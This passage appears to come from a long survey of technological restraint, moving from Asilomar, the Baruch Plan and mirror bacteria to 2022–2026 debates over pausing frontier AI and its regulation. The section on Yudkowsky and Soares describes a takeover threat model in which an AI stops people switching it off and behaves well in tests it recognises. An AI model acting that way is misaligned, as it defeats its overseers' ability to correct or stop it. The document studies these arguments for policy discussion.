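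By then the dangers seemed smaller. Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Researchers found in experiments with mice that viral DNA inside the bacteria was much less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

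James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon regretted it and thought the scientists had caused a needless scare. Asilomar was probably a false alarm for ordinary experiments, but it did little harm. The full moratorium lasted about seven months. The later rules slowed work on insulin, but diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, and human insulin from bacteria reached the market in 1982. The rules were also easy to relax, because they depended on estimates of risk that scientists could test.

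Critics of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA objected to who made the decisions and which questions they covered. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, later defended this, arguing that the participants had no time for these questions and would never have agreed about them. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that by treating the problem as one of laboratory safety, the scientists made it one that only they could solve.

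The conference did not address weapons, which was a serious omission. Soviet scientists attended while their government was setting up a huge secret programme to use the new biology for weapons. But the participants could hardly have stopped that programme, and trying to might have kept them from agreeing on safety.

Wright's objection is harder to answer, because citizens proved capable of judging the question. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard, halted some of the research and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business. The board listened to scientists on both sides for months, then recommended letting the work continue under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's, so the scientists lost little by having to convince residents.

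### The Baruch Plan and the lessons people draw from it

Asilomar succeeded among scientists who mostly wanted the same thing. Thirty years earlier, governments had tried and failed to control a far more dangerous technology. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining. This would have made cheating easier to spot, since inspectors who found a country secretly enriching uranium would not have needed to determine its purpose.

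Under the American plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it wanted to keep its veto. At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was useless without Soviet agreement, and Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb.

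Hatz found that scholars draw conflicting lessons for AI from this period. Boudreaux and his co-authors conclude that no country will accept a proposal that preserves a rival's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also explain why the plan failed, but they stress that from 1944 to 1951 governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the idea of international control. Someone who read only Boudreaux might give up on an ambitious treaty, but the other two papers could encourage her to draft one before the next crisis.

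Scholars also disagree about secrecy, and their work does not settle whether an AI company should publish its methods. Grace saw some use in Szilard's efforts at secrecy, but Ord concludes from the wartime spying that an AI project could not keep its lead secret for long, so its developers must not leave safety research until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can do harm because it prevents proper discussion and destroys the trust countries need to cooperate.

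A third dispute is whether inspectors could check compliance with an AI treaty as they check nuclear material. Many of the scholars doubt it, because software is easy to hide. Baker thinks the problem could be manageable if inspectors concentrated on the specialised chips that AI models need. But Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium, since they give off no radiation, and that anyone can copy a finished model once its developer releases it.

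Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because a policy that would fail for AI can be as instructive as one that would succeed. This is reasonable, but she selected 43 works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history and excluded those that made no recommendations for AI, which favoured works that reported lessons. A deeper problem is that the early nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can find out whether Stalin would have accepted fairer terms.

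### Dangerous viruses and mirror bacteria

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" research hoped it would help them recognise dangerous viruses in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape.

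In October 2014, after several accidents in American government laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make flu or the viruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous. It also asked researchers to pause current work voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted 10 of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such research. The review covered only a handful of projects in the following years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension until officials had written a stricter policy.

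Experts never came close to agreeing about the danger. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a laboratory doing this work had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier replied that the risk from his own laboratory was less than once in 33 billion years, over a million times lower. The government could act without settling the question because it funded the work, but it had no such power over laboratories with other funding.

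The campaign against mirror bacteria started much earlier in the technology's development. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check. They thought it could cause lethal infections across much of the living world. Some of the scientists had hoped to build mirror cells.

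"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", published in 2024, asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support the work, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Nobody is close to building such bacteria, and the paper estimated that it would take at least a decade. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists mostly argued about where research should stop. Some wanted to restrict mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a cell make mirror proteins, while others thought these would be useful for making drugs. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells. At the end of 2025 the restraint was still voluntary.

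The case for not creating mirror life comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions for assuming the worst. The odds are unknown, the possible harm is enormous, and scientists would lose little by stopping, since chemists can make mirror molecules without a living cell. This attempt at restraint is promising, but scientists have not yet had much incentive to abandon it.

### What frontier AI shares with these cases

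The table leaves out the Ming fleet because the court ended the voyages for reasons other than fear of what the ships might do. The entries are judgments, and the cases are too few and too deliberately chosen for statistical analysis.

| Case | Who had to hold back | Ease of checking | Commercial value | Military rivalry | Shared picture of the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | One government and its subjects | Fairly easy | Low | Little after 1638 | Among rulers, yes | Lasting restriction, not a ban |
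| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Perhaps dozens of laboratories | Hard, but funders had influence | Low at first | Hidden | Partly | Short pause, then adjustable rules |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Chiefly two rival powers | Possible with intrusive inspection | Uncertain | Intense | Yes, after Hiroshima | Failed |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Laboratories with US government funding | Fairly easy for the funder | Low | Little open rivalry | No | Temporary and partial pause |
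| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | A few laboratories | Easier now than later | Low | None known | Largely | Voluntary restraint so far |
| Frontier AI | A few leading companies, with others behind them | Possible for large data centres, hard for software | Very high | Intense | No | Undecided |

Frontier AI is easier to restrain because only a few companies build the leading models, and they need large numbers of specialised chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could use this by tracking the production of chips, moving all large clusters into monitored data centres, and limiting how much computing anyone could use to train a model. People could keep using existing models. But if someone had already built a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to watch any small cluster that could run it.

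The advantage may not last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need only 1/243 as much after five years. A limit on chips alone would become easier to evade, which is why both proposals would also restrict some research.

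AI's commercial value is a more familiar obstacle to restraint. Maas thinks restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these features absent or weaker in AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* makes a similar point by comparing AI with nuclear power. The commenter argues that politicians will find it harder to support strict rules for AI because a company can train and release a model within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later.

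AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping its spread, because once it exists, people have the designs and know the benefits. The nuclear record fits this badly. Governments failed to prevent the atomic and hydrogen bombs, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Boudreaux and his co-authors think the treaty against the spread of these weapons became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting them. Bombs also need scarce materials, whereas a finished AI model is a file that anyone can copy, so the essay's claim may well hold for AI.

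Rival governments are also less likely to stop while they disagree about the harm. Agreement about the harm may not be enough, since everyone knew what an atomic bomb did after Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan still failed. An AI disaster might produce similar agreement, but Korzekwa warns that the public's reaction is hard to steer. After Chernobyl, many people concluded that countries should abandon nuclear power rather than build safer reactors.

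Korzekwa also points out that the danger from most past technologies grew roughly in proportion to how much of them people built. A country that builds half as many reactors has about half the waste, so partial restraint still does some good. But if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a rule that stopped nine developers out of ten might only postpone it. Grace thinks people are too quick to dismiss a temporary delay as worthless. Ten more years would be valuable if researchers used them to learn how to build such a system safely, but much less so if the remaining developer used them to catch up.

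## Arguments for speed and for restraint in AI, 2022 to 2026

The value of a ten-year delay also depends on what people would lose while they waited. Philosophers and forum contributors had argued about this for years, but the question was fairly academic until November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write essays and computer programs. More than a million people tried it within a week. The argument now affected a large industry and its investors.

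### Counting delay as death

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made a blunt case for speed in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023). He lists the precautionary principle among his enemies and claims it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. He expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes, so he argues that any slowdown will cost lives. He calls it "a form of murder" when people die because someone prevented the AI that would have saved them.

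He also claims that people invented the principle to stop nuclear power, but West German officials first used it mainly against air and water pollution. "Murder" is the wrong word too, since a government that delays a technology is usually trying to save lives. But his point about the number of deaths still holds, because 20,000 patients die during the delay in the hypothetical drug case.

He counts only the deaths from false alarms. Leaving out the deaths from missed hazards would be justified if AI were harmless, and in an essay that June he had argued that AI will not want to kill anyone because it is not alive and wants nothing. Samuel made much the same argument to Wiener in 1960. The monkey's paw is still a good answer to it, because the paw wanted nothing either and still did harm.

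It also matters which AI a government delays. Self-driving cars could prevent many of the roughly 1.2 million road deaths each year, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, helps people look for new drugs. A limit on training larger general-purpose models would not stop either of them. Andreessen could reply that general models will speed up every kind of research, and von Neumann's remark about lions and lambs gives him some support. But then the deaths he blames on delay are ones a future system might prevent, and nobody can count those the way they count road deaths.

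### Whether a pause would ever end

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, makes a more interesting case for speed. wolajacy, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI carries a real risk of extinction, but thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of that kind, and that a pause now would probably mean never.

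wolajacy attributes AI progress to rising investment and Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Progress looks exponential, wolajacy says, but the effect disappears once you control for how much companies spend. Investment depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment, so wolajacy argues that a pause would frighten away investors, who would be hard to win back. Progress would then depend on Moore's law alone.

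If spending fell to a hundredth of its former level and the price of computing halved every two and a half years, cheaper chips would make up the loss in about 17 years. The delay would be temporary, but more than a billion people would die during it, which would matter a great deal if superintelligence could have saved them. wolajacy's two forces also leave out better methods. If the computing needed for a given ability also kept falling by a factor of three each year, the recovery would take little more than three years. It would probably take longer in practice, since fewer researchers would find fewer improvements.

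AI has been through two "winters", in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, when funders lost faith and withdrew most of their money. Researchers came back both times. But those winters followed disappointing results, and no government had ordered researchers to stop. A legal ban can outlast the reasons for it. Many countries have banned human cloning for decades, and hardly anyone campaigns to lift the bans.

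In *Live disagreements with people around me*, published three weeks before wolajacy's essay, Grace (2026) calls the fear of a permanent stop "kind of crazy". She compares people with this fear to someone on fire who refuses to let her put out the flames in case he can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as good as its supporters think. She also thinks that those who fear a permanent stop trust today's society far more than later ones, and would make huge sacrifices to keep the decision with today's society.

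Her analogy is a bit too easy, because a man on fire knows he is on fire. One of her earlier examples also counts against her. American regulators kept strep A vaccines out of human trials for about thirty years, although everyone knew that vaccines are useful. The trials eventually resumed, so she can fairly say that the delay wasn't permanent, but that makes little difference to a sixty-year-old hoping for a cure.

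People who oppose a pause often argue both that it would kill the technology and that it would fail because China or some other rival would carry on. These objections conflict, because the technology would survive if a rival carried on, and nobody would lose a race if everyone stopped. Investment could also continue during a pause. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which one company stops its work on more capable models, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. Investors would have less reason to panic if the company were still selling its existing models.

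### Bostrom's surgery

wolajacy writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", meaning that people now alive will otherwise die of old age and disease. Bostrom worked out the consequences in "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

He counts only people who are alive now, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing, and from then on people die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do. That gives them an average of about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, it kills everyone. With a probability *p* that it goes badly, building it gives people more expected years than never building it when

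(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as *p* is below about 97 percent.

The figure is so high almost entirely because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence only doubled the years people had left, to 80, the limit would fall to 50 percent. The figure also comes from comparing building superintelligence with never building it, while most people who want a pause would like to build it later, when it is safer. Bostrom therefore adds safety research that reduces the risk over time. People should then keep waiting while another year would reduce the risk enough to make up for the deaths during that year.

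In a simple version of the model, the best moment to go ahead is when the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *k*)

where *m* is the chance that a person dies in a given year now, *n* is the same chance after a successful superintelligence (1 in 1,400), and *k* is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, *k* is about 0.105.

The answer depends heavily on *m*, the yearly chance of dying. If people have 40 years left on average and *m* stays constant, it is 1 in 40. But most people alive are fairly young, and only about 1 in 130 die each year. The table starts from a 20 percent risk of disaster.

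| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if 1 in 40 people die each year | Best wait if 1 in 130 do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None |
| 10 percent | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |

The right-hand column is more accurate for short delays, though its figure of 11 years is slightly too high because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. So even someone who cares only about people now alive, and who thinks superintelligence would let them live for over a thousand years, might want to wait a decade if safety research is making steady progress, but if it is making almost none, waiting only leads to more deaths.

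Bostrom also tries versions in which later years count for less or life gets better as well as longer. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off, such as the old and the sick, shortens the wait, because they have the least time left. Under many of his assumptions, he recommends moving quickly until a system is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before using it fully, since researchers can learn most about safety from the real system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan requires a company to stop when it is closest to an enormous profit. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

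The 2026 model leaves out future people, so the deaths during a delay count for much more than they did in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). In that paper, counting future people made a delay of ten million years worthwhile. Bostrom does not offer the newer result as his final advice. Anyone who gives future people even a little weight will probably want to wait much longer than the table suggests.

Another problem with the comparison to surgery is that a surgeon asks the patient first. This operation would have eight billion patients, and an 80-year-old has much better reason to agree to it than her granddaughter. Bostrom in effect treats death from old age as a terrible evil that justifies the gamble. Jonas, who had doubts about curing ageing, might well have disagreed, and his rule forbids taking such a gamble merely to make life better.

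### No second try

wolajacy's slogan reverses the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They think that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone on earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies train AI models, which is by adjusting billions of numbers until a model's answers score well. Nobody writes the model's goals into it, and no one can reliably tell from the numbers what it will aim at in new situations. They compare this with evolution, which shaped people to seek out sugar because it contains energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that contain almost none. A model trained to be helpful might likewise end up pursuing something that only resembled helpfulness during training. If it were far more capable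 than people, they argue, it would have reason to take resources people need and to stop people from switching it off, and it would succeed.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that trial and error won't work, because engineers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everybody, and the methods must then work the first time on a system that can. They therefore want a worldwide halt. They suggest that nobody should run more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without monitoring, and that governments should be prepared to destroy a data centre whose owner refuses.

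Goertzel (2026), who has spent much of his career trying to build machines of this sort, calls Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. The best reason to doubt the thesis is that each new model may be only slightly more capable than the last, in which case developers should see most bad behaviour in models too weak to defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that some model must still be the first that could win, and that a clever model may behave well during tests because it recognises them.

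That answer is a good reason to worry, but it does not make failure nearly certain. First attempts sometimes work. The space shuttle carried two astronauts on its first flight in 1981, and they landed safely. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim more than much of their policy requires. Someone who put the risk of such a bad outcome at 10 percent could still want strict limits.

Sceptics often ask for a detailed account of how an AI would kill everyone. Nielsen gives three reasons why this is hard to provide, which he calls "persuasion paradoxes". If a person can describe the method in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. A convincing account would also make people act to prevent the disaster. And the most direct way to convince anyone is to publish a workable plan for human extinction, which most people are sensibly unwilling to do. Szilard and Einstein had an easier task in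 1939, because they could tell Roosevelt which element might explode and why. Nielsen's explanation is fair, but someone making a baseless warning could use it equally well, so sceptics can reasonably ask for other evidence, such as how models behave in tests.

The size of the steps will depend largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better ones. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each improvement doubles the speed of research. If each one needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes under seven, and an unlimited number would fit into four years. If each one needs three times as much work as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the third more than two years, so progress slows even though the AI doing the research keeps getting better.

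Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sets out evidence on both sides. Ramez Naam points out that AI still automates only short pieces of research at OpenAI, and he expects successive gains in ability to speed up research by less and less. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI has progressed faster, but that each unit of progress has cost more. On the other side, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR guesses that AI caused most of the recent acceleration there, perhaps 80 percent. The estimate relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own measure of ability, so outsiders can't easily check it. Such a speed-up could also be followed by diminishing returns.

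### Building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, does not think disaster is certain, but he wants people to be able to stop AI development. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that making AI safe takes time, and that people may not have enough of it before AI reaches each new level of ability. Having AI do most of the safety research would help, but the AI would need time too. He says that anyone who accepts that time could run out, and still rejects restraint, has a policy for those cases that amounts to "our plan is to die".

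The phrase is memorable but a little unfair, because any policy is fatal in some circumstances. If governments halted AI and an engineered plague then killed everyone, when a better AI could have found a cure, a critic could say that they had planned to die too. Carlsmith's main recommendation is more modest. He wants governments to "build the brakes" so that they can slow down if the evidence gets worse. This is another case of option value, and even someone who thinks the risk is small could favour it.

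The halt may not hold for long, because better methods would make any chips that inspectors missed more useful. A plain halt is also simpler than one that lets countries approve new systems once they are safe. Approval would require an international body to examine the systems, and countries might have to share valuable secrets with each other. They could postpone deciding how to handle this, but would have to decide quickly if the halt began to fail.

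Carlsmith also describes ways restraint could make things worse. It could concentrate AI, and the power that comes with it, in very few hands. Democracies might hold back while dictatorships caught up. A clumsy rule could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. A halt could also create an "overhang". If companies stop training new models but keep improving chips and methods, they may advance several steps at once when the halt ends, and society would have less time to adjust than if they had never stopped. He still thinks the case for restraint is strong in principle, and that the hard questions are about what governments can do in practice.

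The worry about dictatorships divides people who agree on much else. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and wants to slow the pace, still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. He would pause now and try to negotiate, then resume slowly if China insisted on racing. They disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. A country with a two-year lead could slow down for one year of safety work and stay ahead, but not for ten.

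### Defence before restriction

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but not his indifference to its direction. In "My techno-optimism" (November 2023) he proposed "d/acc", in which *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and *acc* stands for acceleration. The idea combines Bostrom's differential technological development with a strong distrust of central authority. Buterin wants people to speed up work on technologies that protect without giving anyone power over others, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and software that is hard to break into. He thinks societies stay freer where defence is easier than attack, citing mountainous Switzerland as an example.

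Buterin does not think defence will always be enough, and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at roughly 10 percent. In January 2025 he suggested an emergency brake that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI machines would contain a chip that needed weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep the machine running. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so the three bodies could not stop one company while letting its rival continue. This is a clever answer to the fear of domination, but somebody has to choose the three bodies, and the brake does nothing until most of the world's powerful machines contain the chip.

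Telling which inventions are defensive is also difficult, as it has long been. Nielsen mentions implants and other technology that might make people intelligent enough to stand up to a superintelligence. If they work, they could also make a murderous cult more capable or give someone a new way to tamper with people's brains.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI calls for emergency measures to slow it down. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) they compare it to electricity. Factory owners could buy electric motors before 1900 but gained little until they rebuilt their factories around the motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. A model may pass an exam for doctors long before hospitals, insurers and courts have worked out how to rely on it, and people can use that time to keep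 AI under human control.

They prefer resilience to keeping powerful models in a few hands. Their best example is fraudulent email. Nothing in a request for a persuasive message shows whether it is for a sales campaign or a swindle, so a company cannot easily train its model to refuse only the swindlers. An email provider can check the sender and the links, and can block the message whether a person or a model wrote it. They also argue that restriction is brittle, because if safety depends on only three companies having a dangerous model, one theft can undo it, and everyone else will have had no practice at coping.

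This applies Wildavsky's theory to software and has the same limit, because people cannot learn from a disaster that kills them all. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such disasters are speculative and that nobody can give a meaningful probability for them. That is a reason to distrust a figure like Buterin's 10 percent, but not to act as if it were zero. Their comparison with electricity is also weaker for AI that acts on its own. An electric motor went unused until the owner rebuilt his factory, but a program that can break into computers can do so without anyone reorganising a hospital first.

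### If the machine obeys

Even if someone solved the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, and a superintelligence did exactly what its owner asked, Nielsen's worry about the power it would give a dictator or a cult would remain. Safety research alone would therefore not be enough, and it might make things worse by making an unreliable weapon reliable.

One objection is that most science is held back by slow experiments rather than a lack of intelligence, so even superintelligent researchers would have to wait for results. A study of whether a drug slows ageing, for example, takes years however clever its designers are. Nielsen accepts that some of these delays will remain, but thinks a superintelligence would remove many others, for instance by using robots to collect data faster. He adds that if superintelligence were not approaching, he would leave the dangers of science to future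 generations, because people have handled them surprisingly well so far.

A more hopeful reply is that the police, doctors and ordinary citizens would have obedient machines too and could use them against the dictator or the cult. That works where defence is about as easy as attack, as Buterin hopes. Where attack is much easier, distributing the machines widely gives the cult what it needs, while limiting them to a few people creates the kind of ruler Lewis feared.

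### Babel and Bensalem

The old images of technology have returned along with the old arguments. Andreessen's manifesto describes the mastery of nature: "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us." This is cruder than Bacon's view, because Bacon thought people had to obey nature before they could master it.

Pope Leo XIV favours a slower pace in the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence" and uses the story of the Tower of Babel. He signed it on 15 May, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, a letter about the treatment of workers in industrial economies. Soon after his election in 2025, Leo XIV had compared AI to another industrial revolution.

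In Genesis, people who share one language decide to build a city and a tower that reaches heaven, to make a name for themselves. God confuses their speech and scatters them, and they stop building. The story is an odd warning against a dangerous technology, because the tower never falls and nobody gets hurt. The builders' fault seems to be pride, which fits the charge of technological hubris. But they are also one people working on one project, and a reader who fears central power could see the scattering as a rescue.

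Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal, has this second fear. In "Voyages to the End of the World", a 2025 essay for *First Things*, he and Sam Wolfe search Bacon's *New Atlantis*, *Gulliver's Travels* and two modern comics for the Antichrist, the tyrant who in Christian tradition rules the world before its end. Like Weinberger and Faulkner, they suspect that Bacon's piety was a cover, and that he meant science to replace Christianity. In one of the comics, *Watchmen*, a brilliant man kills millions of New Yorkers in a faked alien attack to frighten the superpowers into making peace.

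Thiel thinks something similar could happen without the aliens. He told the journalist Ross Douthat in June 2025 that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about existential risk and the need to regulate. People would accept a world government because it promised to keep them safe, and it would then hold back science permanently. Caplan saw a similar danger in a world government with no rivals, and this danger is a serious objection to Bostrom's scheme of universal surveillance.

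Thiel's argument is much less persuasive against a treaty on chips. Inspectors have checked nuclear material in most of the world's countries for over fifty years, and this hasn't led to a world government. His fear also applies to the AI race, which he would rather not stop. If one company or country gets an obedient superintelligence well before anyone else, it may be able to rule people without promising them safety. Douthat made a related point to Thiel, that the Antichrist might find his investments useful. They include Palantir, the data-analysis company he co-founded, which makes software used by armies and police forces. Thiel answered that he obviously didn't think that was what he was doing.

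## The burden of proof in AI rules and the calls to slow down, 2023 to December 2026

Thiel expects governments to demand power in return for safety. But the United States has mostly let companies sell digital technology first and dealt with any trouble later. The policy analyst Adam Thierer defended this approach in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and that courts and lawmakers can deal with smaller problems afterwards.

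Thierer's main example is the internet. American officials decided in the 1990s that private companies should lead its development, and nobody needed a licence to start a bookshop or an encyclopedia online. He thinks a regulator who planned for the worst would have prevented much of this. He is probably right, since nobody in 1995 could have proved that a search engine would be good for society.

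Thierer's critics look at different evidence. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff describes companies that took people's personal data without asking them or the government, waited out the protests, and made small concessions once everyone had got used to it. Thierer also relies on lawsuits to correct mistakes, but the internet, his best example, largely lacked that safeguard because a 1996 American law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

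In 2024 Thierer proposed a moratorium on new AI regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The idea was itself precautionary, since nobody had shown that most of those laws did any harm.

### Letters and speeches

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that works on existential risk, published an open letter. It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. This is a heavier burden than drug companies carry, because they do not have to show that a product will be good for society. More than 30,000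 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, who had set up a new AI company that month, but no leading laboratory stopped.

OpenAI's leaders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, rejected the idea of stopping. In *Governance of superintelligence*, they wrote that preventing superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Dario Amodei of Anthropic objected for a different reason, recalling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or break into computers to any significant degree, so he thought studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

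That is a good answer about research, but it is weaker about government because lawmakers could have used the six months to start writing rules. In June 2026 Amodei himself worried that the first official steps were at least a year behind the technology.

By then American policy had moved further from what the letter called for. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

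In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a shorter statement. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The second condition was new. Even a developer that proved its system safe would have to wait until the public supported it. This answers the complaint of the mother in Chandler that nobody had asked her. But the statement doesn't define how to judge whether either condition has been met. If a tenth of the experts still object, for example, people could disagree about whether there is a consensus.

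OpenAI replied to such worries in a blog post the next month, saying that "obviously, no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to control them (Rediff, 2025). The October statement, however, was about development, not deployment. The difference became important in 2026, when some of the worst incidents happened while companies were still testing their models.

### Tobacco, oil and the stories people tell

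In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophe, and asked a group of experts what to do instead. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) drew lessons from three earlier cases. Tobacco companies had evidence that smoking caused cancer but spent decades denying it. Oil companies' own scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately while the companies cast doubt on it in public. The early internet showed how hard it is to add security to a system once everyone depends on it. The experts concluded that California should "trust but verify" by making developers publish what they know, letting outsiders test models, and protecting employees who report dangers.

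The tobacco case supports disclosure only where a company already has evidence of harm. The makers of leaded petrol hardly looked for such evidence, so a duty to publish would have produced very little. Like most such collections, the three precedents are also flawed because people chose them after seeing how they turned out.

In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev examined manifestos from people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI development, and scholars concerned with present harms such as discrimination. They argue that dramatic visions of the future narrow the range of policies governments consider, particularly when the writers treat that future as almost inevitable. Governments then choose between saving the world and winning the race, and neglect practical questions such as who should inspect a hospital's software.

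This seems right about politics, but a frightening story can still be true. Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer practical rules to speculation, but even practical rules have to allow for accidents that have not happened yet, as the rules for nuclear power stations do.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document how they built a model and summarise what they trained it on. If training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the law presumes that the model carries a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it, reduce the dangers found, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can contest this presumption but must supply the evidence. Developers do not need approval before selling a model. The European Commission may restrict or recall it later, but must justify doing so.

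California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires less. Large developers must publish a safety plan, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state, but they decide what the plan contains. Illinois went further by requiring audits. An auditor can catch a company that breaks its own rules, but a company with weak rules may pass easily.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone knows how to write such a duty so that a reluctant company cannot evade it. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its working policy. He still supports independent audits, and thinks the risk reports published so far have often embarrassed the companies that wrote them, which suggests the reports are worth having.

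The companies' own policies once went further than the law. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped the pledge and said it would not hold back unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under the new policy, a competitor's progress could release Anthropic from the burden of proof, which the 2023 pledge had placed on it regardless of what other companies did.

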